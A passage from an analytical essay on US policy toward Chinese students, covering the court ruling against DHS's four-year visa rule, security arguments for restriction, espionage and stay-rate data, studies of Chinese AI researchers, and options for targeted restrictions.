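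Education associations and labour unions sued in August. On 14 September, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge F. Dennis Saylor of the federal court in Boston blocked it with a preliminary injunction. The government said the rule would protect national security and prevent fraud, a claim Saylor described as "border[ing] on the absurd". On 16 November he struck the rule down.

Saylor ruled that DHS had not explained how the new system would catch more fraud. Officials would have had complete, unreviewable discretion over extensions, but only after a student had spent four years in the country. He said DHS had also not shown that the benefits would outweigh the "immense costs" of abandoning the existing system. He also found that the limits on changing course were not reasonably related to the purpose of the student visa, Connolly and Rose reported. Congress had created the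 F-1 visa so that foreigners could study in the United States, and in his view DHS was trying to discourage them from doing so. The finding about the visa's purpose is harder for the government to get around, because it concerns how much power Congress gave DHS. DHS could answer the other objections by writing a fuller justification. The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a ruling, which would run to mid-January 2027.

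In October 2026 the administration also proposed a $70,000 fee for OPT. Like the four-year limit, the fee would apply to every nationality. On current numbers it would affect far more Indians than Chinese, since India had 182,201 graduates on OPT in 2025/26, about three times as many as China. Few new graduates could pay the fee themselves, so most would need an employer willing to cover it.

### China's warning and the 2026 summits

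China protested the day after DHS announced the four-year rule. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that American restrictions on exchanges served nobody's interests and that China "reserves the right to take reciprocal countermeasures". The rule also shortened journalists' visas, so Chen reported the warning as a hint of retaliation over both students and journalists. But *China warns of reciprocal countermeasures after U.S. shortens foreign journalist visas* (Tang, 2026) reports that Lin's warning came with a demand that Washington drop its policies against Chinese journalists. *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also connects the threat to journalists.

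That reading also fits the rule better. The rule would have given Chinese journalists 90 days and other foreign journalists 240, but Chinese students would have had the same four years as other foreign students. Lin's complaint of discrimination against particular countries was therefore accurate for journalists but not for students.

Trump has continued to defend Chinese students, but in May 2026, the month of a summit with Xi, he spoke of 500,000 rather than 600,000. In an interview, the Fox News host Sean Hannity told him that people worried about the students' intentions. Trump replied that "we worry about that" too, but that removing half a million students would bankrupt colleges at the lower end, according to Mediaite's *MAGA Fumes After Trump Argues For 500,000 Chinese Student Visas, China-Owned Farmland*. The actual number of Chinese students was barely half that. Experts quoted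 by Spill thought the interview was unlikely to change minds in China, where it had received less coverage than his earlier remarks.

After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, China published a list of eight agreed outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They included tariff reductions covering $30 billion, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The list did not include students, whom Trump had written into the June 2025 trade deal.

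## The security case for restriction and the case for openness

Trump defended admitting Chinese students mainly because they pay tuition and because it was part of his dealings with Xi. China hawks in Congress want far fewer of them for security reasons, and two months before Rubio's announcement they introduced a bill to bar them all.

### The hawks' argument

Some hawks regard every Chinese student as a risk. Ambrose reported that Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called each one "an agent of the Chinese Communist Party", willing or not. Risch said that students are debriefed when they go home and that the Chinese government can go after the families of those who don't.

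Senator Ashley Moody, a Republican, argued in *Congressman Moore Introduces Stop CCP VISAs Act* (2025), published by Rep. Riley Moore's office, that Chinese law forces the country's nationals to engage in espionage. She was presumably referring to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law does not order every student to spy, but a student approached by an intelligence officer would have little legal basis for refusing to help.

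State scholarships create more specific obligations. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to seven universities that ran joint programmes with the China Scholarship Council, a government funding body. The committee's *CCP on Campus* (2025) says that the council's students must return to China after their studies and serve the country for at least two years. They must also report to a Chinese embassy or consulate every three months on their progress, laboratory work and publications.

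The programmes were small, with places for up to 15 graduate students a year at Dartmouth, 40 at Notre Dame and 60 at Temple, according to ClickOrlando's *Republicans urge US universities to cut ties with nefarious Chinese-backed scholarship program* (2025). The University of California, which had three campuses on Moolenaar's list, replied that international students and partnerships were "critical to scientific progress". But all seven universities closed their programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar applauds universities for ending programs tied to 'malign foreign influence'*.

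The hawks' main claim is that skills learned in American laboratories reach China's military. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked six universities, including Stanford, Purdue and Carnegie Mellon, where their Chinese students had previously studied. It published the answers that September in *From Ph.D. to PLA* (People's Liberation Army). All six had students from Chinese universities with links to the military or the defence industry. Some came from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that develop weapons, drones and other military technology. One American university had 1,139 Chinese graduate students in staff posts and paid 402 of them from federal grants or contracts.

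One of the universities replied that all its money from national-security agencies paid for "fundamental" research, meaning work intended for open publication. The committee answered that people inside a laboratory learn much that is never published, including raw data, prototypes and early signs of which ideas will work. That is a reasonable point. But the committee traced where students came from and not what they did after graduating, so the findings cannot show how often American training is used to develop Chinese weapons.

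The committee also accused the Biden administration of failing to enforce Proclamation 10043, citing graduates of the Seven Sons it had found on American campuses. That accusation is too strong, since consular officers refused nearly 2,000 visas under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021. Some of the graduates may also have been in fields that the proclamation exempts.

### The Stop CCP VISAs Act and the cases behind it

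The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* (2025) would bar any Chinese national from receiving an F, J or M visa for study or research (M visas are for vocational courses). Its one operative sentence makes no exception for undergraduates, harmless subjects or opponents of the Chinese Communist Party. Riley Moore, a Republican congressman from West Virginia, introduced the bill in March 2025 with five co-sponsors, but it has not become law.

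Moore's office cited three cases, but in each one prosecutors established less than his argument needs. In 2022 a jury convicted Ji Chaoqun, a former electrical engineering student at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, of acting as an agent of China without notifying the US government. He had gathered background information on engineers and scientists whom Chinese intelligence might recruit, but prosecutors did not charge him with stealing technology. A University of Minnesota student who flew a camera drone over a naval shipyard in Virginia pleaded guilty to photographing a defence site without permission, an offence that does not require proof of working for a foreign government. In the third case, five students in Michigan who had photographed a military exercise involving Taiwanese troops faced charges of misleading investigators and destroying evidence, but had not been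 tried.

Ji's conviction proves that Chinese intelligence has used a student, but none of the three cases involved anyone taking research out of a university laboratory. The America First Policy Institute's *America's Student Visa Program Should Not Give China a Pass* mentions a closer match, Yanqing Ye, a researcher at Boston University. Prosecutors accused her in a 2020 indictment of hiding her links to China's military, but an indictment does not prove guilt.

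### The universities' and scientists' reply

Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a national roundtable on research security, had answered much of this in testimony to Congress before Rubio's announcement. She called MIT's refusal to take postdoctoral researchers from the Seven Sons a sensible limit, but wrote that "vague, broad concerns about Chinese students are not warranted by the evidence". She accepted that Beijing could threaten a student's family, but said she knew of no evidence that the United States had lost any significant scientific information through such threats.

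Risch and Zuber disagree about what to do when evidence is scarce. Risch reasons from the Chinese government's capabilities, while Zuber relies on what it is known to have done. Coercion is hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it is rare than it would be for a crime like burglary. But if coercion were as universal as Risch claims, some of the many thousands of Chinese graduates who have settled in the United States would probably have described it.

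Zuber also noted that people born abroad make up 43% of scientists and engineers with doctorates in the United States. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, called the foreign graduates who stay "an important source of talent" in Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering Talent*.

After Rubio's announcement, Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum said that "blanket suspicion" of Chinese students violated fairness and due process, and warned that it signaled to the world that America "no longer welcomes global talent". In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government, which is some evidence that suspicion had already done harm.

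Another argument concerns values. Laura Ingraham said on Fox News in November 2025 that China does not send students abroad to become "champions of individual freedom", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Laura Ingraham's Viral Clash With Trump Prompts Her To Tell Real Reasons*. Emily Baum, a historian of modern China, told the Los Angeles Times that American universities expect students either to stay or to take democratic values home with them. Neither offered evidence about what returning students believe.

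### How common is theft by students?

Officials usually cite investigations when they argue for restriction. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) quotes Christopher Wray, who said as FBI director in January 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology. That figure covers all suspects, including hackers and company employees, and an investigation may find nothing.

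The best count from which shares can be calculated is in Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), a study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration. It lists everyone publicly identified as spying on American soil from 1990 to 2019, including people charged but not yet tried. Of the 1,485 people listed, 184 were born in China. Universities were the victims in 0.3% of cases, or four or five cases in thirty years, companies in 16.3%, and the government in nearly all the rest.

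Nowrasteh used a very broad definition of spying. More than half of the people on his list had broken arms export laws, and many of those were supplying Mexican drug cartels. Excluding the arms cases leaves 670 people, and universities still account for less than 1% of cases. He could not count students separately because the sources record visa types inconsistently. A student who stole from an employer after graduating would be counted as a case of theft from a company.

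His results also lend some support to restriction. A foreign-born person's chance of being identified as a spy was about 1 in 2.2 million a year, roughly six times that of a native-born American. He concluded that the government should keep excluding individuals who pose a threat, but that the danger was too small to justify a ban on travel and immigration from China.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where its researchers could identify the actor and the purpose, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees and 41% involved private Chinese citizens. Hacking featured in 46%. The 41% amounts to at most 92 incidents in more than two decades, and many of the private citizens were company employees or hackers. By comparison, the United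 States had more than 250,000 Chinese students in 2025/26 alone.

CSIS left smuggling cases and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits out of its list, and warned that the list was incomplete. It also described Chinese nationals who come to work or study as "a fertile ground for recruitment", partly because many have close family in China. It said Americans of Chinese descent were "very unlikely to be recruited". Hawks can fairly cite this to support checking students by nationality, but not to support suspicion based on ethnicity.

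Known theft by students is therefore rare, both as a share of Chinese espionage and as a share of Chinese students. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF, names students among the people China uses but concentrates on theft by company insiders. However, these counts leave out much of what worries the Select Committee. A student who learns to design better drones at an American university and then goes home to work in a military laboratory has usually committed no crime, so would not appear in them. The number of graduates who leave matters more to that concern.

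### How many graduates stay?

Moolenaar called the student visa system a "Trojan horse for Beijing" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Dr. Mung Chiang (President of Purdue University)* (March 2025). He cited a Harvard study in which only 25% of Chinese graduate students intended to settle in the United States or another Western country.

In practice, most Chinese scientists and engineers who earn American doctorates on temporary visas stay in the United States. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency, tracks temporary visa holders after they earn their doctorates. Its *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) shows that about 13,150 of the 15,800 Chinese graduates from 2017–19, or 83%, were still in the country in 2023. Its *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S.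 visas* (2026) shows that 85% of Chinese graduates from 2012–14 were still there after about ten years, compared with 68% for all nationalities.

In an earlier round of the same survey, the Chinese rates were 88% after five years and 81% after ten, according to NCSES. The five-year rate has since fallen slightly and the ten-year rate has risen, and neither change indicates a mass departure. But the newest figures are from February 2023, so they cannot show whether graduates began leaving after Trump returned to office.

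They also cover only people with doctorates. Chinese undergraduates and master's students may go home much more often, which could explain part of the gap between Moolenaar's figure and the government's. Hawks can also point out that 17% of three years of graduates is still about 2,700 people, or 900 a year, though not all of them went to China. But a ban would have kept out nearly five scientists who stayed for every one who left.

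The United States may also gain from the work of those who leave. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked American doctorates awarded since 1980 to later publications and patents. Among graduates who remained active in research, about 10% had left the country within five years and 25% within fifteen. Among those working on AI, between 20% and 30% had left within fifteen years. These rates include Americans, so the rate for foreigners alone must be higher.

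The team then checked which countries' patents cited the leavers' research. American companies and institutions made about 70% of the citations to work published before a scientist left, and about 50% of those to work published afterwards. The destination country's share rose from 2% to 10%. So American industry still makes more use of the leavers' research than their new countries do. But those figures are averages across all destinations, and military use often doesn't appear in patents, so they are only a partial answer to the committee.

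### What the studies of AI researchers found

AI is a hard case for both sides because it has military uses and American laboratories depend heavily on people from China. A Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, revisits a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were then working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

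The ten who left included some very influential people. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best AI systems that anyone can download, and American start-ups build on them. One returning researcher can matter a great deal, so the United States can suffer a serious loss even if most stay.

Sheehan and Zhuang were more worried about newcomers. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. More Chinese researchers seemed to be staying in China from the start. Sheehan and Zhuang partly blame visa delays and suspicion, but the pandemic and better Chinese laboratories also contributed. The figures do not show how much of the change American policy caused, and they predate Rubio's announcement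 by more than two years.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025), a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of 201 of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model shook American markets in January 2025. More than half of the 201, 111 researchers, had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Only seven of the 49 had gone from China to the United States and stayed.

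Supporters of restriction can cite the 49 as people who took American training to a Chinese competitor, while opponents can cite the 111, whom no American visa rule could have stopped. Zegart and Johnston argued that the United States must compete harder for talent.

The study cannot show that Chinese researchers usually go home, because it started with people who had worked for DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Carnegie's sample started with people already in the United States. Most Chinese AI researchers in America could stay even if most of DeepSeek's American-trained staff left.

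The figure of 49 is also open to some doubt. Zegart and Johnston relied on OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of research, which listed some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at Otsuka, a drug company. Those are unlikely employers for people building language models in China, and the catalogue may have merged the records of different researchers with the same name. If so, DeepSeek probably owed less to American training than the study suggests.

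The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two more papers, and the number of authors grew to 356. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 had never worked or studied outside China and 80 had some American affiliation. Those 80 were the most cited group, and most were now in China. Johnston and Zegart described two separate problems: the United States trains researchers who leave, and China now produces leading researchers who never come. A visa ban would address the first problem by ending that training, but would not address the second.

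### Four ways to restrict

A ban by nationality, like Moore's, is the only option that fully addresses Risch's concern. If the danger comes from Chinese law and pressure on families, it applies to music students as much as to students of missile design. But Moore's bill covers only study and exchange visas, so a Chinese engineer could still come on a work visa, and hackers don't need a visa. The ban would also deprive the United States of almost everything that universities value in Chinese students, including the large majority of doctoral graduates who stay.

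Restricting visas by field, as Rubio proposed, would spare students in subjects such as music. The Select Committee wants closer checks on graduate applicants in AI, quantum science, semiconductors, biotechnology and several other areas. Focusing on such fields addresses the concern about military technology more directly, but they are also the fields in which American laboratories most need foreign scientists. Closer checks would do less damage than refusing everyone in a field, if officials could complete them quickly.

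A rule based on ties to particular institutions can be narrow or very broad. MIT's rule on postdoctoral researchers covers seven universities. The committee would deny visas to people affiliated with 58 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps to run, and to everyone on a China Scholarship Council grant. The 58 include Peking University and Tsinghua, two of China's best. Yang Zhilin earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua, so such a rule might have kept him out of Carnegie Mellon, but it would probably also have excluded many of the 87 researchers who stayed. According to The Federalist's *These Chinese Researchers At U.S. Universities Have CCP Ties* (2026), the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative group, also wants tougher vetting of institutional ties and has compiled a list of more than 10,000 Chinese scholars on J-1 visas.

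The narrow version comes closest to a position both sides accept. Zuber defends it, and it covers the people whose links to the Chinese military are easiest to establish. It would miss students from ordinary universities whom Chinese intelligence recruited later, and anyone who concealed a connection.

The remaining approach is to control the research and leave most visas alone. In 2024 Congress barred Chinese citizens from working at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories without a waiver. Rubio, then a senator, wanted the same rule at all 17 Energy Department national laboratories. Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act would deny federal money to scientists whose foreign collaborations pose a security risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's committee determines DOD fails to protect taxpayer-funded defense research*. Purdue has restricted funding from hostile countries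 and sabbaticals in them, and the University of Illinois is closing its joint engineering institute with Zhejiang University.

Such controls can reach collaborators who never leave China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had collaborators in China, and no student visa policy would have prevented them. The controls also let universities keep Chinese students in classrooms and most laboratories. But they depend on universities knowing who is working on what, and the University of Maryland told the committee that it "does not comprehensively track the type of research students are conducting".

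Moolenaar complained to Purdue that universities were "failing to retain these skilled individuals", but his committee also wants to restrict OPT for Chinese graduates in sensitive fields. Without OPT, more of them would have to go home.
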